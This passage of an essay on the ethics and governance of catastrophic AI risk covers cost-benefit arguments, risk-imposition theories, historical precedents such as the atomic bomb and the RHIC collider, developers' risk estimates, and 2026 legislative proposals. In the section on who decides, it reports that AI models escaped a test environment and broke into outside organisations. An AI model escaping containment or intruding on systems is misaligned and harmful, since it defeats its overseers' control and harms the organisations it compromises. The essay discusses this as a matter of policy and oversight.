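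Many people think it is fanatical to let tiny probabilities decide what we do. We could ignore any chance below some limit, but then a million donors might each ignore a contribution that would matter when combined with the others. The worry about fanaticism is also more relevant to a single donor than to a government deciding whether to allow a system that might well kill everyone. If the researchers who put the risk at 5 or 10% are even roughly right, a government could change that risk by more than a tiny amount.

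Governments have more reason to worry that they don't know which policies help. A pause in AI development might give researchers time to make systems safe, or it might let a less careful country take the lead. People also disagree about whether the long future would be good, and some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist. Large stakes can't settle these questions, because they increase the harm from a mistaken policy as much as the benefit from a sound one.

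### Duties to the living

In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that we have a duty to help the distant future because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice comparatively small. This is plausible for a person deciding where to give a tenth of their income, but less so for a government that followed the reasoning to its conclusion. If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any reduction in that risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation.

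Living people have claims that a greater total benefit to others doesn't cancel. A state owes its citizens the pensions it promised them, just as a borrower must repay a loan even if a charity would make better use of the money. On a person-affecting view, nobody has a comparable claim to be created, and the non-identity problem makes it unclear who could complain about a worse future.

People may also favour those close to them. Parents may save their own child before two strangers, and a generation might likewise give more weight to its children than to people in the year 3000. If each generation counts half as much as the one before it, all later generations together count only as much as the present one. With 30 years to a generation, this equals a pure time preference of 2.3% a year, although it is based on personal ties rather than on when people live.

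Partiality excuses people from helping more easily than it permits them to do harm. Parents may spend their money on their own child's education, but they may not poison a stranger's child to pay for it. A generation could therefore reasonably refuse to make itself poor for the sake of a vast population in the distant future, but it could much less easily justify enriching itself by leaving later people under rulers they could never remove.

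The standard arguments for longtermism also leave open how much there is to do. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney think these arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which falls short of the claim that society should invest much more in the far future.

### Prevention that pays for itself

Much of the disagreement disappears if preventing catastrophes is already worthwhile for living people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it is, using the methods US agencies use to evaluate road safety. They start from Ord's estimates that the risk of catastrophe over a century is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. These imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

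Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that they would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At a cautious $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if future people did not count at all.

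The weak point is the 0.1, which Shulman and Thornley defend by saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the decade might go. This seems reasonable but isn't a measurement. If the true figure were 0.05, the benefit on these cautious assumptions would be $323 billion, and the measures would fail the cost-benefit test. With the government's main estimate of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be about $805 billion, and they would still pass.

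Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If the risk from AI is anywhere near Ord's estimate, that is a tiny fraction of it. Jones also argues that people's own interests justify large spending, but with his units corrected, this holds only if the risk is several percent.

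Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for policies that pass this test, because voters would reject a government that made extreme sacrifices for the distant future. They would add measures that mainly help later people, such as refuges, only to the extent that living people are willing to pay for them. They also claim that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That may be true of pandemics, where both views support much the same measures. It is doubtful for superintelligence, because the measures whose costs they estimate don't include a long delay. In one of the earlier examples, Bostrom's model for existing people allowed a launch at a 19% risk, while the impersonal view would have required waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

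### Which disputes depend on future people?

Disputes about basic precautions mostly don't depend on how much distant generations count. Testing dangerous systems, securing laboratories and preparing for engineered diseases can all be worthwhile for people alive today. Accepting a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for higher incomes is a bad gamble for living people who are strongly averse to risk, even if future people count for nothing. People who disagree about these policies usually disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or whether the precautions would work.

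The weight given to future people matters a great deal when the living would gain from taking the risk or would have to give up a lot to reduce it. That weight largely determines how long a sick person should have to wait for a safer superintelligence, how much risk is acceptable at launch, and whether to build refuges that only survivors would use.

The rate of pure time preference also matters for losses that begin late. In the earlier example, quick automation makes people richer for 150 years and then permanently lowers well-being from 80 to 50. Suppose the population is constant and we compare outcomes impersonally. At a rate of 1.5%, quick automation is worthwhile if it raises well-being by more than about 3.5 points during those 150 years. At 0.1%, it would have to raise well-being by about 185 points, more than twice the level of 80 that people would have without it.

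## When may a risk be imposed on people who cannot agree to it?

A comparison of total well-being can favour quick automation even if one group gets the gains and another bears the losses. Adding up expected benefits has the same flaw. For example, a factory might add a month to the life expectancy of each of its 1,000 customers, while its fumes take two years from each of its 20 neighbours. The customers gain about 83 years in total and the neighbours lose 40, so the sum favours the factory, although the neighbours get nothing from it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, objects that this method makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own benefit and imposing it on someone else for one's own benefit.

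### Between forbidding every risk and allowing any

If people have a right that others not injure them, how likely must an injury be before the risk of it violates that right? Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a house. If only actual injuries count, a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does nothing wrong as long as the chamber is empty. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only philosophical sketches.

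A fixed limit on each risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death, doesn't solve the problem, because someone exposed to 10,000 separate risks of that size in a year has about a 1% chance of dying from one of them. The reason for imposing a risk matters too. An ambulance driver may put other road users in more danger than a man who drops bricks from a tall building for fun puts the people below, but only the man dropping bricks does wrong.

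In 2003, Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel and from ambulances and deliveries by road. The factory fails this test because its neighbours only lose. It might pass if they also got something worth more to them than two years of life expectancy.

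Much depends on what the system includes. Almost everyone is better off with modern technology than without it, so if the system includes all technology, the benefits of vaccines and electricity could be used to justify any dangerous project. It seems better to ask whether people could keep the benefits without the particular risk. Someone may be able to benefit from AI in medicine without any company building a superintelligence quickly. If so, the medical benefits do not justify exposing them to the danger.

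Hansson's test also needs a standard for when a system works to someone's advantage. A pedestrian killed by a car has not gained from the traffic system in the end, even if it improved her prospects beforehand.

### Before or after the gamble

Contractualists compare people's objections to a principle one at a time instead of adding them together. They disagree about which objections to compare when outcomes are uncertain. On the ex ante view, as *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it, the strength of a person's claim depends on the expected value of a policy for that person beforehand. On the ex post view, it depends on what happens to people in the end, even if nobody can yet identify those people.

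The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends an ex ante view, imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other fully protects 999 children in 1,000, so about 1,000 die. If a 0.1% chance of death is less bad than the certainty of a limp, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so the ex ante view recommends it. The ex post view recommends the first, because each child who dies has a stronger objection than any child who limps.

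Both views have odd consequences. If doctors knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, those children would face certain death, and the ex ante view would switch to the first vaccine even though the number of deaths was the same. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that knowing who the victims are should not matter so much, and that the ex ante view also leads to objectionable rules. For example, a lottery that killed a few people for their organs might improve everybody's chances of survival. But the ex post view seems to forbid much of ordinary life. Planes will occasionally crash into houses, and the people they kill have a stronger objection to air travel than any passenger has to taking a train instead. Suikkanen proposes a mixed view that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

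The two views matter for AI because an AI catastrophe might kill everyone at once. In a world of eight billion people, one technology could give each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, while another could carry a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies.

| | Independent risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
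| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Survivors if deaths occur | Almost everyone | Nobody |

The independent risk would almost certainly cause between 7,700 and 8,300 deaths. About that many people now die every 70 minutes, by Bostrom's figure for the world's daily deaths. People would notice the new deaths and could withdraw the technology. The shared risk would most likely cause no deaths and give no warning.

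The ex ante view treats the two technologies alike if people care only about their own survival. It can count the shared risk as worse if people would also mind losing everyone they love and everything they have worked for. If the ex post view discounts each objection by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it, it has the stranger result that the independent risk is much harder to justify than the shared one, because somebody is almost certain to die. If it does not discount them, the strongest objection is one person's death in both cases. Neither version makes the shared risk worse merely because it would kill more people at once, since contractualists don't add up different people's objections.

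Other theories do treat the shared risk as worse than the independent one. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that losing *N* lives costs society at least *N* times as much as losing one, and that reasonable people are averse to risk. A small chance of killing everyone is then at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. Kent also counts future lives. If the population stayed at ten billion for the next billion years and each person lived 100 years, 10¹⁷ people would live in that time. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them would be an expected loss of 100 billion lives, and the independent risk involves no comparable loss. For someone who counts only living people and adds up deaths, the two risks are equal. Someone who cared mainly about equality could prefer the shared risk, because nobody would end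 up worse off than anyone else.

### What could justify a risk to people not yet born?

Consent is the simplest justification for risking someone's life. It makes surgery permissible, but Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery leaves it out. No government could get eight billion people to consent to anything, and requiring it would let one person block any new technology. Living people can at least object, and others can change the plan in response. People born in 2200 cannot consent to a risk taken now, and by the time they can object, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

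Compensation can make up for some risks that people did not accept. Courts order careless drivers to pay the people they injure, and insurance makes sure the money is available. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices, because on that view the risk was already justifiable to them before they suffered any harm. The ex post view can explain this more easily because it counts their injuries directly. The article deals with routine risks, which it separates from the one-off, large-scale risks that Frick discusses.

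Compensation is much less useful for a global catastrophe. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the deaths of 1% of humanity would create a liability of $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output, so no company could pay it. Money could not remedy extinction or a permanent tyranny either. It is also unclear how much to pay people who would not have existed without the policy that harmed them, which is the non-identity problem again.

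Reciprocity justifies much of the risk in traffic, since each driver both creates danger and bears it. Overlapping generations can share risks in a similar way, but people in 2200 can do nothing to endanger us. We might justify taking risks for later generations' benefit on the grounds that earlier ones did the same for us, but the risks would fall more heavily on each new generation. If every generation took a 1% chance of causing human extinction, the first would face one such risk, while the hundredth would exist only if none of the previous 99 had caused extinction.

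The best argument for imposing a risk on later generations is that they may gain greatly from the technology. They could benefit from its cures, wealth and knowledge for thousands of years, whereas the people who built it would enjoy these for a few decades. Suppose people in 2200 would have a well-being of 60 without superintelligence, 100 if it went well and 20 if it led to permanent tyranny. If the risk of tyranny were 10%, superintelligence would raise their expected well-being from 60 to 92. A person who cared only about expected well-being should accept any risk below 50%, so we should not assume that later generations would want us to refuse every gamble.

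The argument fails for extinction, because the future people who lost out would never exist. If a launch went ahead and humanity survived, most people alive in 2200 might be glad that somebody had taken the risk. That would be true whether the risk had been 1% or 99%, so we could not use their gratitude to judge how large a risk was acceptable.

Hypothetical agreement might avoid this difficulty if, as in Rawls's theory of savings, nobody knew which generation they belonged to. The result depends on who takes part. If everyone in the agreement is sure to exist at some time, a risk of extinction threatens only the lives it would cut short. If they might turn out to be people who never exist, it threatens far more, but this assumes that never existing is a loss. The result also depends on their attitude to risk. In the example above, people who cared only about the worst outcome would reject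 even a 1% chance of tyranny.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, because people never made the promises they would have made under other circumstances. Doctors do rely on presumed consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they may do so because she needs the operation and waiting until she wakes would be dangerous. For someone who will be born in 2150, delaying the launch of advanced AI by ten years now would do little harm and might make the launch much safer. The people with the strongest reason to hurry are alive and ill today, and they can be asked what they want.

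### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether an explosion might start a nuclear chain reaction in the air or the oceans. They worried most about nitrogen. If an explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world.

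A 1946 Los Alamos report explained why a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Its three authors deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions supplied it. But they also said that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work. The report came out a year after the first test, so it may not match exactly what the physicists had worked out beforehand. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, as evidence that they already knew ignition was impossible. Edward Teller, who co-wrote the report, was slightly less reassuring in a letter of October 1945. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test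 than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts at the time of the test.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. He said calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's account, published in 1959, so Kent infers that Compton did regard about three in a million as the limit of an acceptable risk.

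About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so this limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Almost none of those people knew that the project existed. Compton might have said that the war justified the secrecy and the risk, though Germany had surrendered two months before the first test. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, warns against treating the project as a guide to later technologies, partly because it took place during a total war. Still, the case shows that people can reason well about physics but carelessly about how much risk to accept, and that the public may have no way to correct them.

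### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that the collider might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter. If a strangelet had a negative charge and lasted long enough, it could turn everything it touched into more of the same matter and eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory's director chose four physicists to review the danger, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

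The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, concludes that established physics firmly excludes a catastrophe. For strange matter to cause one, it would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to survive and be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory, and noted that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

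Kent criticized how the reviewers interpreted this evidence in the first version of their report. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. The reviewers nevertheless wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

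After Kent's criticism, they removed this remark and refined their calculation, which lowered the most cautious bound to about 1 in 100,000. With six billion people then alive, that bound still allows 60,000 expected deaths. Another group of physicists had derived a bound of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life from the observed rate of exploding stars. They called it "safe and stringent", but Kent pointed out that it allows 120 expected deaths. He thought nobody would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, so this bound alone could not show that the experiment was acceptable.

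The leader of the second group called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. An ex ante contractualist might agree, because a risk of 2 in 100 million is small for each person. Kent himself compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. His argument adds risks across people, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects doing that. But a government that already adds up expected deaths when it regulates factories and roads has no good reason to stop when the deaths would all happen at once.

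Kent compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaling this up to the whole population gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for a global catastrophe. Counting future lives would lower it to about 1 in 10²². Evidence can sometimes show that a risk is below even these limits. Some people also feared that the collider might make empty space collapse into a different state. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened without causing this, and the collider would add only 2 × 10¹¹, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance below 2 in 10³⁶.

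One objection is that Kent's limits leave out the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. Kent partly agrees, but he replies that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the laboratory had told the public that the risk was negligible. He also rejects the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. He argues that we would not excuse an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year on the ground that far more die naturally.

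None of this means that the collider was dangerous. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says that the flaws he found do not affect the theoretical arguments for its safety, and his later paper accepts that the true risk may be zero. The reviewers in turn said that their case had never depended on the Moon. The remaining doubt is whether the theory might be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that for everyone else this possibility may be the main part of the risk. The total chance of catastrophe is

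P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose an argument, if sound, implies no risk, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is flawed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total risk of catastrophe is then one in ten million, or 600 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Nobody measured these two probabilities for the collider, but the example shows how reliable an argument must be to rule out a very small risk to everyone.

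Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what risk would be acceptable. That was reasonable for physicists, but it left the question unanswered when the experiment began. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate well before the experiment began.

### The odds that AI developers give

Several heads of AI companies have spoken publicly about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2023) reported an early estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported a later one and remarks by xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

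| Who | When | What they said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | Fortune |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Musk | By September 2025 | "as high as 20%" (Axios' summary) | Axios |
| Pichai | 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Axios |

These remarks are hard to compare because they describe different outcomes or no specific outcome. Axios had asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", which it explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but his answer could also cover a tyranny or a terrible war. He gave a 75% chance that things would go "really, really well", which leaves no chance of a middling outcome, so his figures are probably rough. His estimate may not have risen since 2023, because "go wrong" and "really, really badly" may not mean the same thing. Pichai gave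 no number and also said that he was optimistic.

The figures are also a different sort of evidence from the collider bounds, because they are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. They seem to cover the whole future of AI, whereas Compton's limit concerned one series of tests.

These estimates are far above the limits that people proposed for the bomb and the collider, even after generous allowances. If only one in 100 of the outcomes that Amodei had in mind would kill everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.25%, which is more than 800 times Compton's limit and amounts to 20 million expected deaths. A higher limit may be reasonable for AI because it might save many more lives than a particle collider could. But under Hansson's test, the benefits would have to justify the large risk for each person exposed, including people who would gain little.

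Compton at least named a level of risk at which he would have stopped, which nobody does in these remarks. Musk said in July 2025, after his company released its Grok 4 model, that AI would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". That may be reason enough for him to risk his own life, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the risk.

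## Who has the right to decide?

A few companies now mostly decide, on everyone's behalf, whether to take the risks of advanced AI. Leaving that decision to them is harder to justify when the harm could be permanent.

People who lose an election usually accept the result, partly because they can campaign against the winners and vote again a few years later. If a law turns out badly, the people who live under it can repeal it, so they keep some control even over decisions they opposed. They would have no such control over an AI system that nobody could switch off, so the decision to deploy it would have to be legitimate when it was made. Many countries apply a milder version of this idea by requiring a larger majority to amend the constitution than to pass ordinary laws.

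Waiting also does irreversible harm to people who die in the meantime. Patients who might have been cured therefore have a claim to be heard, and a higher standard of legitimacy can't simply mean giving a veto to anyone who objects.

### Everyone who is affected

Roman law contained a maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. The modern version, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of a 2025 statement against superintelligence, similarly argues that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains.

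Nozick thought that being affected by a decision doesn't by itself give someone a right to help make it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer may change all their lives, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. She may decide alone because it is her life. Owning something doesn't include a right to endanger other people with it, so an AI company can't make the same argument by saying that it owns its computers. Nozick's example therefore supports a right to make many private choices that affect others, but not a right to launch an AI that might kill them.

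A deeper difficulty, which the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, is that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, and that depends on who takes part. He concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any option might affect, which comes close to giving the whole world a vote on everything. A worldwide vote fits decisions about human extinction, which would affect everyone alive, though it seems absurd for a local bus route.

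Some theorists would give a say only to people whom a government can force to obey. On this view, a Kenyan would have no say in how the United States regulates its own companies. But a worldwide tyranny, or AI systems that nobody could control, would hold power over Kenyans too, so for the worst outcomes this view leads to much the same answer as giving a say to everyone affected. The two views differ on less severe harms, such as a permanent loss of jobs in countries that never adopted the technology.

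Other theorists would give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. A dying patient may lose the only chance of a cure if advanced AI is launched late, while a healthy child may lose 70 years of life if the launch goes wrong. People who disagree about the launch will probably also disagree about whose stake is larger. Equal votes avoid that dispute, but they let the healthy majority outvote the sick. Under either system, individuals can influence the decision but can't block it. People not yet born are also affected, but they can't vote or object.

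### Four candidates

The table compares four groups that might decide whether to build or release a system that could cause a permanent loss.

| | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Most detailed | Profit, and fear of rivals | To owners, customers and courts |
| Scientific experts | Good on the danger, but not on how much of it to accept | Reputation and funding, sometimes from developers | Mostly to other experts |
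| National governments | Often borrowed from developers | Growth, security and the next election | To their own citizens |
| An international body | Borrowed from its members | Whatever its members can agree on | To governments, and only indirectly to people |

Developers know less about their own systems than people might expect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its own tests only after this disclosure and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Competition also discourages companies from acting on what they know. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate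 a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt sees no sign that the companies can or will arrange this themselves.

Experts can estimate a danger, but this gives them no special authority to say how much of it other people should accept. The physicists who reviewed the safety of the Brookhaven collider recognised this when they declined to name an acceptable level of risk.

Voters can remove their national government, but the US government, for example, answers to only about 4% of the world's people. Governments also depend on others for their knowledge of AI. A peer quoted by Westminster Brief says that government laboratories did the early nuclear research, whereas private companies are developing AI. The US government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's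 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

An international body would come closest to representing everyone affected. However, it would get its information and powers from states, some of which don't represent their own people. If a few powerful members could block its decisions, their rivalries would also affect what it decided.

No group does well on all three counts, so sensible arrangements divide the work, and they succeed only if nobody can go ahead alone. Developers would have to disclose what they know, independent scientists would test the systems, and elected governments would decide how much risk to allow, preferably under an international agreement.

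### When anyone can go ahead alone

Suppose ten laboratories could each release a system that would do great harm. All ten want what is best for humanity, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. The chance that none makes this mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one laboratory releases the system is about 40%. With 20 laboratories, it would be about 64%.

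When several people can each take a step alone, someone will take it more often than is best, even if all of them are altruistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong's reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the laboratory that releases a system is the one that judged it most favourably. Commercial incentives make this worse, because a company that would profit from a release has a reason to judge it favourably.

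Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone, and describe three ways to follow it. The laboratories could share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. Each laboratory could allow for the unilateralist's curse in its own reasoning, since one that thinks a system is safe when nine equally competent ones think it harmful is probably mistaken. Or they could defer to a vote or an institution, even when they disagree with the result.

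Requiring more laboratories to agree prevents harmful steps but can also block good ones. The next table assumes that each laboratory also has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good step harmful.

| Laboratories that must agree | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a good step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Practically zero |
| 2 of 10 | 9% | Practically zero |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | Practically zero |
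| 6 of 10 | 3 in a million | 6 in 100,000 |
| 9 of 10 | Practically zero | 9% |
| 10 of 10 | Practically zero | 40% |

If any laboratory can veto a step, good steps are blocked as often as harmful ones go ahead when any laboratory can act alone. A majority vote makes both mistakes very rare, but only because the laboratories err independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, which wrongly passes a harmful system 5% of the time, the chance of releasing that system is 5% under every voting rule, and the laboratories need a different kind of test. Real developers use similar methods, so their errors are probably only partly independent.

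A group can later reverse a decision to block a good step, but it can't undo an irreversible release, so the risks of the two mistakes diverge over time. If the ten laboratories judge the same step afresh every year and any of them can act alone, there is a 92% chance that at least one takes a harmful step within five years. If all ten must agree, the chance that a good step stays blocked for all five years is only about 1%. Real vetoes would last longer, because people tend to stick to their opinions and some benefit from obstruction. Delay can also lead to deaths.

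### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes agreed to pause their research. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next.

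The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the scientists postponed the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this basis in 1976, and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience without the disasters they had feared.

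Critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. This helped the participants reach agreement in a few days, but it narrowed the dispute from what the technology was for to how to contain it. Many participants also had an interest in the outcome, because they wanted to get back to work and avoid legislation.

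In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped decide whether Harvard could go ahead with a planned laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council halted the riskier experiments, and a panel of residents without expertise in the field spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The panel then recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. This is only one case, but it suggests that ordinary people won't block every technology that frightens them.

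The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is a weak model for AI. The biologists could study their bacteria in containment. They also worked mostly in universities, and the National Institutes of Health could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. AI developers are companies with investors and rivals, and no single funder could stop them all.

### Who decides now

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu (whose model of slow adoption appeared earlier), and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according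 to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

The two conditions divide the decision sensibly, because scientists judge whether superintelligence would be safe and the public judges whether it is wanted. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public must agree, or who would check. If a small group of dissenting scientists could prevent a consensus, the ban might never end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

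Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have since proposed bans. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace, evade or disable the human authorities, and restrict their "precursors". More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government left room for narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

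The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted little progress without government backing. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests that MPs had not debated the bill six days earlier.

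The American bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Its supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

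The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, and some people would say existing systems already meet it. Sobel's definition depends on what a system could do to the authorities, which people might not know until the system exists. Under either bill, the officials and experts who applied the definition would therefore make much of the real decision.

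A milder American bill would set up a government programme to evaluate advanced systems, including any that approached superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to a Senate committee without a floor debate, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

Developers have also made proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. In a second part in November, he added principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Outside evaluators would reduce developers' knowledge advantage, but companies would still decide what to release unless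 the law gave someone else the power to refuse.

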